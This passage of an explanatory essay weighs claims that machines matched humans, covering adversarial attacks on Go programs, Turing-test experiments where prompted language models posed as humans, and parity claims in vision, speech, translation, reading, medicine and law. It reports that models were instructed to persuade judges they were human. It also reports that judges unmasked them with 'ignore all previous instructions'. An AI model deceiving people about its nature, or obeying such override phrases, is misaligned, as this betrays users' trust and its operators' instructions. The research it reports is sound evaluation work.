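KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training it won 47 percent of games against the patched program, using a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence after it had run for longer, along with two others:

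- **More training on ring positions.** A new adversary won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42 percent of games to the last one at that same depth of search. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent at 512 positions a move but only 4 percent at 4,096.
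- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It lost 78 percent of games to a retrained adversary.

The defences made attacks less reliable and forced attackers to use more resources, and protecting a program against any one fixed attack took few resources. But none of the defences stopped an attacker who could adapt. Most of the attacks that worked were new versions of the ring attack, which a beginner can learn to avoid.

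### Whether "superhuman" means average or worst-case strength

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". A forum explainer of the research went further with the title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Its author had first called it *Go has been un-solved* but changed the title after readers objected. They had a point, because "solved" has a precise meaning in game theory that applies to checkers but has never applied to full-sized Go.

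The argument for judging a program by its average strength is that people rank each other this way. A human champion who falls for an odd trap is still the champion. The adversary also had advantages that no human challenger gets, chiefly unlimited practice against an opponent that never learned from losing. Someone who could play Ke Jie millions of times without him learning from the games would probably find a weakness in him too.

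That argument applies better to the computer adversary than to Pelrine, who memorised a strategy and used it to beat programs he had never trained against. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that seems fair to both sides. They consider a program robust in the human sense if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo does not meet this standard, though it would very likely beat any human in an ordinary match on even terms.

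In 1997 and 2016, people took these announcements to mean that machines would win matches against the best humans playing their normal game. Average strength is therefore the right test, and the verdicts in the table stand. Lee's remark about an entity that cannot be defeated concerns the worst case, and it was wrong about every program that researchers have attacked this way. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not try the ring on it. AlphaGo probably had the flaw too, since the programs modelled on its published design have it.

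## How to judge a claim that a machine passed for a human in conversation

Anyone who tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation has to make up the rules, and the choice of rules can decide the result. The rules of chess and Go, by contrast, existed long before any program played them.

### Turing's test and Turing's prediction

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a guessing game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in writing, without seeing them, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The test has no time limit, and to pass, the machine must mislead the interrogator as often as the man did.

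In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would correctly pick out the machine at most 70 percent of the time. Contest organisers later turned this into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of judges in five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) treats the figure only as part of the prediction, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, call its use as a pass mark a misinterpretation. Turing's later remarks support this reading. In 1952 he told BBC listeners that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass. Unless he had become much more pessimistic in two years, he didn't regard the level he expected by 2000 as a pass.

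Most recent experiments set the pass mark at 50 percent, because a judge who can't tell a person from a machine will pick the machine as the human half the time. This seems a fair substitute for Turing's standard, which was how often interrogators are wrong when the game is played with a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran that version 37 times, and the interrogators were right in 16 games, which is not statistically different from guessing.

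The strength of a claim that a machine passed for a human depends on the pass mark, how long the conversations lasted, how skilled and motivated the judges were, whether they compared the machine with a person side by side, and what character the machine was playing.

### Characters that excuse bad answers

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a chatbot that played a psychotherapist. It mostly turned users' statements back into questions, which a therapist can do without knowing anything about the world. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum never announced that ELIZA had passed a test, and these users weren't trying to detect a machine. In three recent experiments, judges who were trying to tell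 humans from machines took ELIZA for a human only 17 to 23 percent of the time.

PARRY, which the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby presented in 1972, imitated a patient with paranoia. Colby's team sent psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients. Of the 41 who replied, 21 correctly identified the program, which is no better than chance. But the psychiatrists couldn't ask their own questions, and a paranoid patient may plausibly dodge a question, change the subject or turn hostile, as a program does when it can't interpret the input. Weizenbaum mocked the method by proposing a model of an autistic child that consisted of a typewriter that never replied.

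The best-known claim came in June 2014, when the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test "for the very first time". Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations at the Royal Society in London, and Goostman convinced ten of them. With so few judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 19 to 51 percent, so the event couldn't establish that Goostman would fool even 30 percent of judges in the long run. One judge fewer would have made the score exactly 30 percent, which is a pass if the rule was "at least 30 percent", as in The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight*, but a fail if it was "more than 30 percent", as in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test*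 (2014). The program had scored 25 percent in 2008 and 29.17 percent in 2012, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post celebrating the result.

The chatbot Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute ignorance to the boy's age and odd English to his nationality. Critics immediately said the character was there to mask bad replies.

The 30 percent mark is also very low. In a 2025 experiment, paid online workers judged ELIZA to be the human in 27 percent of its games against real people. *Who are you?* describes "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game with more than 1.5 million players, in which people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it only 60 percent of the time. The bots went unrecognised the other 40 percent of the time, which is enough to pass by Reading's standard but not by the 50 percent one.

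### The side-by-side experiment of 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first tried a simpler version, in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported that judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 percent and ELIZA 22 percent. The judges called real people human only 67 percent of the time.

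*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) announced the result of a three-party experiment. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, followed in May 2026. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

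Every language model's prompt told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included the instructions that people got and some recent news. In the "persona" condition, the prompt also described a character as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it worked best in earlier trials of five prompts and seven models. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

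| Program | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Bored judges who guessed would also produce a win rate of 50 percent, so the test included ELIZA to rule this out. Interrogators chose the person over ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so most were paying attention. Some of those who picked ELIZA had also thought about their choice, and picked it because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

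GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly outperformed the human witnesses among both students and online workers. LLaMa with the persona did so only among online workers, and there was no significant difference between it and the human witnesses among students. Without the persona, both models clearly lost to the human witnesses among students, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

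A win rate of 73 percent is odd for a test of whether people can tell two things apart. The interrogators failed to identify the human, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the score. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine can't be more human than humans, so a score above 50 percent means that something went wrong. They have a point, since a judge who always chose the less convincing witness as the human would have been right 73 percent of the time against GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a human, which some real people fit better than others. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

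### Longer conversations and harder judges

Five minutes split between two conversations is short, so the 2026 paper adds a replication in which 205 online workers played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 percent of games and LLaMa 56 percent, while ELIZA won 17 percent. LLaMa had won 65 percent of five-minute games with the same kind of judges. The drop is small enough to be chance, but extra time may help judges a little.

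Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with no time limit. Their interrogators took a median of 12 minutes and correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Their data give this explanation little support, because game length had no significant effect on accuracy. The model and its prompt are likelier causes. GPT-4-Turbo was already old, and it was prompted to answer in formal language, whereas the successful persona used slang. The result shows that a model with the wrong instructions is easy to catch, which Jones and Bergen had also found.

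Judges in these studies earned nothing extra for being right. Rahimov and colleagues compared a two-minute chat with a single partner to a five-minute, side-by-side version that added a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for correct answers. Against a model with a humanlike persona, accuracy rose from 44 percent in the first version to 71 percent in the second. Because all these changes were made at once, we can't tell which one mattered. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, roughly 400 times smaller than the LLaMa that passed in San Diego. The experiment is good evidence that the format matters, but we can't infer much from it about whether large models would fail the harder version.

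The researchers' prompt raises a more serious objection, because the people who wrote it had learned from earlier games what fools judges. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Segersven and Henttonen (2026) have since tested this in a Finnish experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that people got and had it write its own prompt. They predicted that Finnish judges would catch it, since Finnish is scarce in training data and colloquial Finnish differs a lot from the written language. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

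The result is striking, but 36 judges are too few to show that people can't tell the difference. Among the 33 who decided, the true accuracy could be from about 35 to 68 percent. Counting "not significantly different from chance" as a pass also makes it easier to pass in a small experiment, and the same standard made the poker program Claudico look better than it was. The games were long, but judges asked only about five questions on average.

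Judges can be skilled in one subject and not in another. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model could use the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Their Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and were wrong more often than right when they did. In San Diego, judges who knew how language models work had no measurable advantage. The judges who did best there typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions".

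A machine that passes for a human in text may not do so in other media. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, listeners recognised conversations with a machine about 84 percent of the time. In October 2026, according to the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, the American company Tavus said its system was the first to pass a "video Turing test", because 26 of 54 people took it for a human in one-minute calls. A minute is very little time to judge, and with so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 61 percent.

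### Whether the 2025 announcement was accurate or late

Jones and Bergen wrote in 2025 that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. But if a conversation with one partner counts as the test, GPT-4 had already met the 50 percent mark in their own May 2024 result, ten months earlier.

The case for "accurate" is better, because in Turing's three-party game the judge chooses between two witnesses. In 2024, judges called people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so they could still tell the two groups apart somewhat. If they had compared the witnesses in pairs with the same impressions, and guessed whenever both seemed human or both seemed to be machines, they would have picked the person about 57 percent of the time. GPT-4 was close to passing, but the first good evidence of a pass in the three-party game dates from March 2025. An earlier test might have found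 a pass, since LLaMa-3.1-405B had been public since July 2024.

Newspapers reported the result after the journal published it. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) appeared in The Week in June 2026, about 14 months after the crossing date. Like most headlines, it left out the conditions, and a reader could take it to mean that nobody can tell a machine from a person any more. A written standard for this broader claim has existed since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Their rules, which none of the experiments above followed, call for three judges who question each candidate for two hours.

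| Announcement | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972 | Psychiatrists couldn't tell its transcripts from patients': accurate | Passes Turing's test: premature by about 53 years |
| Eugene Goostman, June 2014 | Convinced 10 of 30 judges: accurate | Passes Turing's test: premature by nearly 11 years |
| GPT-4, May 2024 | Judges with one partner did no better than chance: accurate | Passes Turing's test: premature by 10 months |
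| GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, March 2025 | Passed a five-minute test beside a human: accurate | Nobody can tell machines from people in conversation: premature, with no crossing date yet |

### Intelligence or imitation

Many people assume that a machine that passes for a human thinks. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) identifies three groups: people who believe that language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed.

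Turing argued that if we can't tell a person's answers from a machine's, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Segersven and Henttonen add that keeping up a conversation as a member of some group takes a good deal of unspoken social knowledge, so calling it "mere mimicry" understates the ability required. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* attributes the common complaints, such as that the test rewards fooling people, largely to Weizenbaum's reinterpretation rather than to Turing's paper. Jones and Bergen also doubt that tricks alone could get a machine through a side-by-side comparison with a person, since it has to seem more human than the person about half the time.

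Most of the evidence against treating a pass as proof of intelligence comes from the same experiment. Interrogators mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. Not knowing something was among the more reliable signs of a human. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 percent without making the model more intelligent. Playing a part well takes ability, but the model evidently had that ability with or without the persona.

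The 2025 result is strong evidence that models can imitate people in short conversations, but weak evidence of how intelligent they are. A low score is also weak evidence that a machine is unintelligent, because a machine that answers every hard question correctly reveals that it isn't human. Turing anticipated this problem and expected a machine playing the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

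## How to judge a claim of parity with people in perception, language, medicine or law

Most announcements that a machine has matched people are based on a comparison of their scores on the same task, with the machine level or ahead. The machine's score is usually reliable, because anyone with the program and the test can run it again. The human score often comes from a handful of people who did the task once, and most of the claims below went wrong in measuring human performance.

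Four questions expose most of the faults:

- Who were the people, how many took part, and what reason did they have to try hard?
- Did they do the same task as the machine, on the same items and with the same information?
- Do the items favour the machine, for instance by rewarding obscure knowledge that it could pick up in training?
- Does the result hold on new items and in ordinary work?

### Images

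ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. It became famous through an annual contest, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). From 2010, every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then tested it on new pictures. A program had five guesses per picture and scored if one matched the label. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), by researchers at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 4.94 percent and said that this "exceeds the reported human-level performance" of 5.1 percent.

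The human figure came from the contest's organisers, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It is one person's score. In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, the blogger kolbeinnkarlsson identifies that person as Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford. Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute, choosing from an on-screen list of the 1,000 categories. He got about 76 wrong. At its reported error rate, Microsoft's program would have got about 74 of 1,500 wrong, two fewer than Karpathy. The margin of error on the human figure is about 1.1 percentage points either way, seven times the program's lead.

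A second person practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong. If the organisers had used that score as the baseline, machines would have passed the human level in 2013, more than a year before Microsoft's announcement, when the winning program got 11.7 percent wrong. Of the 204 images that both people labelled, both got only 2.4 percent wrong. The contest's winner first beat that figure in 2017. A pair of people is not "a human", but Microsoft's 4.94 percent also came from combining answers, in its case from six networks. Microsoft's best single network got 5.71 percent wrong on a separate set of images, which is worse than Karpathy's error rate.

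The choice of categories also helped the machine, since more than 120 of them are breeds of dog. Confusing similar species or breeds caused 37 percent of Karpathy's mistakes, and not realising that a category was on the list caused another 24 percent. None of his mistakes came from failing to recognise something small or thin, which caused 21 percent of the mistakes made by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The Microsoft researchers acknowledged most of this and warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. They added that programs still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

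Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much better comparison. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog-show judge. The team counted any valid label as correct, since about a fifth of the pictures have more than one. On 1,000 of the original images, the five people scored between 91.9 and 97.3 percent, and the best program scored 95.5. All five beat the programs of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points. The team also tested the people and programs on 1,000 new photographs that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. The people's scores changed by less than a point, while the best program's score fell to 89.6 percent, below those of all five people.

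The people in this experiment had an advantage because they also helped decide which labels counted as correct. Three of them had reviewed the test images at least six months earlier, but the top scorer was not one of the three, so memory doesn't explain the result. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 networks and attributes most of the usual drop in accuracy on new images to scoring that accepts only one label per picture. Such scoring probably explains part of the drop, but Shankar and colleagues had already accepted every valid label and still found a drop of 5 to 8 points.

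Programs did catch up on the original images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two newer programs with the best of the five labellers. The better program scored 98.6 percent and the person 97.4. On objects, as opposed to animals and plants, the person was still ahead by 99.0 to 98.8, a difference of about one picture. The team had first reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by the other program and found that 298 were not clearly mistakes. Roughly 40 percent of the rest would be obviously wrong to a person who knew the categories. A program can therefore match the best person's total and still make mistakes that people don't, as the Go programs do.

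Microsoft's broader claim was thus about seven years early. The labels were also much worse than people thought in 2015. The organisers had estimated that 0.3 percent were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers normally use for testing and put the figure at about 12 percent, partly because they revised the definitions of some categories. Machines now help correct the labels. In an earlier trial by the same group, trained annotators reviewed difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer about half the time.

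### Speech

Microsoft made its next parity claim in October 2016, about telephone calls. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used two sets of recordings. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discuss a set topic. In the CallHome calls, friends and relatives chat about whatever they like. The score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

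A commercial vendor was already transcribing recordings for Microsoft every week, with one person writing the transcript and another correcting it. To measure the human error rate, Microsoft added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. The result is a realistic estimate of how professionals perform on a normal working day, but it doesn't show how well they can do when trying their hardest.

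IBM doubted the figure because an older, poorly documented estimate had put human error at about 4 percent. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, March 2017) reported a new measurement. IBM's contractor picked three transcribers with good records and a fourth to check their work. Each transcriber spent 12 to 14 hours on the first pass through an hour of audio.

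| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's program (February 2017 revision) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's program | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's human error rate on Switchboard falls within the range of IBM's transcribers before their transcripts were checked. The two companies mainly disagreed about whether to compare a machine with ordinary human work or the best human work. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) notes that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and that IBM used the lowest error rate as its human baseline. Either baseline is reasonable if the announcement says which one it uses. The term "human parity" alone doesn't make that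 clear.

On CallHome, by contrast, all of IBM's transcribers did far better than both Microsoft's professionals and Microsoft's program. IBM traced much of the gap between the two human figures to words that Microsoft's transcribers had left out. It called parity on these calls "a distant dream". Switchboard was also easier for machines than it looked, because 36 of the 40 speakers appeared in the training data.

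Nobody should expect an error rate of zero from either people or machines when they transcribe speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that there is no objective record of a conversation apart from what people transcribe, so some of the "errors" are disagreements between transcribers.

In August 2017, ten months after first announcing parity, Microsoft matched the 5.1 percent error rate of IBM's best human transcriber on Switchboard. *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) reported 5.0 percent from a system that ran only a second behind the speaker. That is impressive engineering, but the "super-human" margin over IBM's transcriber is about 21 words in a test of 21,400.

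Results from 2026 still depend on which people the software is compared with. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) asked 20 listeners, apparently not professional transcribers, to write down recorded sentences, some with background noise. The listeners got 95.1 percent of the words right in clean recordings and 85.6 percent in noisy ones, while the best programs got 98.1 and 95.0 percent. By contrast, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) found that its software differed from a human transcript in 5.14 percent of words, twice the 2.57 percent by which two human transcripts differed from each other. The paper calls the gap modest, but it would matter to anyone who has to correct the transcripts.

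### Translation

In March 2018 Microsoft announced parity with professional translators on Chinese news. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. The "tie" declared for the poker program Claudico rested on the same lenient standard. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time, out of context, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the English conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues said that the claim covered one set of news articles and might not carry over to other subjects or languages, and they released their data for others to check.

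Two teams did so within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators, with nearly 14 years of experience on average, to choose between the same human and machine translations. Some saw the Chinese original and judged accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read. All rated both single sentences and whole articles. The table leaves out ties.

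| Judgements that favoured the human translation | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Quality of the English | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The first figure does not differ significantly from half, which agrees with Microsoft's finding. The other three significantly favour the human translator. Raters who see only one sentence at a time cannot detect some mistakes, such as inconsistent names. In one six-sentence article, the human consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

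Context is only part of the explanation, however, because the professionals preferred the human's English even when they judged one sentence at a time. Microsoft had not asked its raters about the quality of the English. Microsoft was wrong about parity, but its system was not far off. Professionals who compared whole articles for accuracy chose the machine translation in 74 of the 178 cases where they had a preference.

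*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that the source texts were also a problem. Test sets at the time were commonly used for both directions of translation, so some of the "Chinese" articles had been translated from English. Translated prose tends to be plainer than original prose, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On articles originally written in Chinese, the machine did not reach parity. Expert raters were also better than non-experts at telling human and machine translations apart. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) drew on these findings to recommend using professional translators as raters, whole documents and original source texts.

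It is still uncertain when machines reached parity. The 2019 competition ratings mentioned earlier give the earliest plausible date, but researchers still disagreed about fluency in 2026. The 2018 announcement was therefore at least one year early, and possibly more than eight.

### Reading

SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. In January 2018 Alibaba and Microsoft each announced that a program had outscored people on the test, and news outlets reported that computers could now read better than humans. Alibaba's program picked exactly the right phrase for 82.4 percent of the questions and Microsoft's for 82.7 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for people.

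The human score on SQuAD came from comparing online workers' answers with one another, not from an exam. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Stanford's researchers collected at least three answers to each question from workers who earned $9 an hour and were told to answer five questions every two minutes. The researchers then treated one answer as the human's attempt and the others as the correct answers, so if two workers marked slightly different phrases, one of them counted as wrong. A second measure gives partial credit for overlapping words. People still led on that measure, by 91.2 to about 88.6, until programs overtook them by early October 2018.

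There was already evidence that programs of this kind did not read as people do. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one program correctly answered "John Elway". It changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The average partial-credit score of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 percent. These programs were older than the ones in the headlines, which may have been somewhat harder to fool.

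In June 2018 Stanford released a harder version of SQuAD, its reading comprehension test, which added questions that the accompanying paragraph did not answer. Programs passed the human score on that version in March 2019.

Declerck and colleagues found similar problems in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best programs beat people on six of them, but on most of the tasks people had answered only a sample of the questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100, about 3 percent of the test, and scored 89.0. The best program answered every question and scored 92.4. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the program's 3.4-point lead may be due to chance. Pay was as low as $3.60 an hour on one task. On another, with no published pay rate, people got 18 percent of the answers wrong.

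The official answers contain errors too. In one BoolQ item, the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes, although the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A program can learn patterns from the training questions that lead it to such an answer, but a careful human reader can't and is marked wrong.

High scores on these tests were also a poor guide to how useful a program was. In early 2023, specialised programs outscored people on most of SuperGLUE. ChatGPT could do far more for its users, but it scored 58 out of 100 on a test of cause and effect where people had scored 100.

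### Medicine

Doctors are harder to recruit than online workers, so medical comparisons have used even fewer people. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), a BMJ review by Myura Nagendran and colleagues, covered 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. The median study used four experts. The abstracts of 61 studies said the AI was at least comparable to clinicians. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning they tested the program on new patients as the cases came in, and only six took place in a real clinic. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias.

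These figures do not show that the 61 claims were false, and many of the programs may have read the images as well as the experts did. But an expert who reads a single scan for a study lacks the patient's history and earlier scans, and no patient depends on the answer. A retrospective study also lets the researchers choose the cases, and the share with disease is often far higher than a clinic would see.

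The best evidence since then comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent most to one radiologist instead of two, and marked suspicious areas. In results published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent without a significant rise in false alarms.

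Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers found between screenings, which the screening may have missed. The Lancet published that result in early 2026, reporting 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse, and it did. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the 81 studies. But it shows that radiologists with AI can match a larger team without it, not that the AI could do the job alone.

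Evidence on chatbots that give medical advice is more mixed. In a randomised study in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The participants often left out important details or missed the right suggestion, a problem that testing the models alone would not have revealed. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may be better at drawing out details.

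### Law

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. The score of 298 out of 400 is high enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

The percentile is much less secure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced it to February sittings in Illinois. February candidates score lower than candidates as a whole because many of them have already failed the exam in July. Compared with a recent July sitting, the same answers put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions are, it was at about the 15th percentile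 among those who passed.

Even the correct percentile would not show how well GPT-4 could practise law. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes two problems with giving a machine a test designed for people: it may not measure the same ability, just as a written test would not measure a dog's intelligence, and it may not predict performance outside the test. A bar exam works for people because somebody who has learned enough law to pass can usually also read a contract, question a client and notice when a case doesn't exist, but GPT-4 could pass and still invent cases.

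Later models did better on the essays. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+ on eight final exams at the University of Maryland's law school. That suggests it wrote at the level of a good student, but nobody has used those grades to work out when a model would really have reached the top tenth of bar candidates.

The verdicts for the five announcements that can be scored individually are as follows.

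| Announcement | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, February 2015 | Lower error rate than one trained person: accurate | Classifies photographs as well as the best trained people: premature by about 7 years |
| Switchboard, October 2016 | As few errors as professionals on an ordinary day: accurate | Transcribes conversation as well as careful professionals: premature by at least 10 months |
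| SQuAD, January 2018 | More exact matches than the human baseline: accurate | Reads as well as people: premature by at least 14 months |
| Chinese–English news, March 2018 | No significant difference in ratings of single sentences: accurate | Translates news as well as professionals: premature by 1 to more than 8 years |
| GPT-4 and the bar exam, March 2023 | Passed with 298 points: accurate | Better than nine in ten candidates: premature, with no crossing date established |

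### Professional work since 2025

Comparisons on real work products have partly replaced exams and benchmarks. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and produced a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation for each. Other professionals then compared that product with a model's, without knowing which was which. This design addresses most of the objections to the earlier tests because the people are experts in the task and work from the same brief as the model.

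The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A score of 50 percent is not quite parity, because ties count in the model's favour, but at 83 percent the professional's work wins only 17 percent of comparisons. So by early 2026, models had passed experienced professionals on short, well-specified office tasks.

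In a test such as GDPval, the brief makes each task easier by supplying the necessary files and a clear request. The model gets one attempt and has no client to satisfy. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, instead used complete freelance projects, such as architectural plans and animations, which had taken people almost 29 hours on average. In October 2025 the best AI agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5 percent of them. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure no longer reflects what they can do. But it dates from within a few weeks of the first GDPval results, when models were already close to parity with people on shorter tasks.

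## How to judge a benchmark that is declared solved

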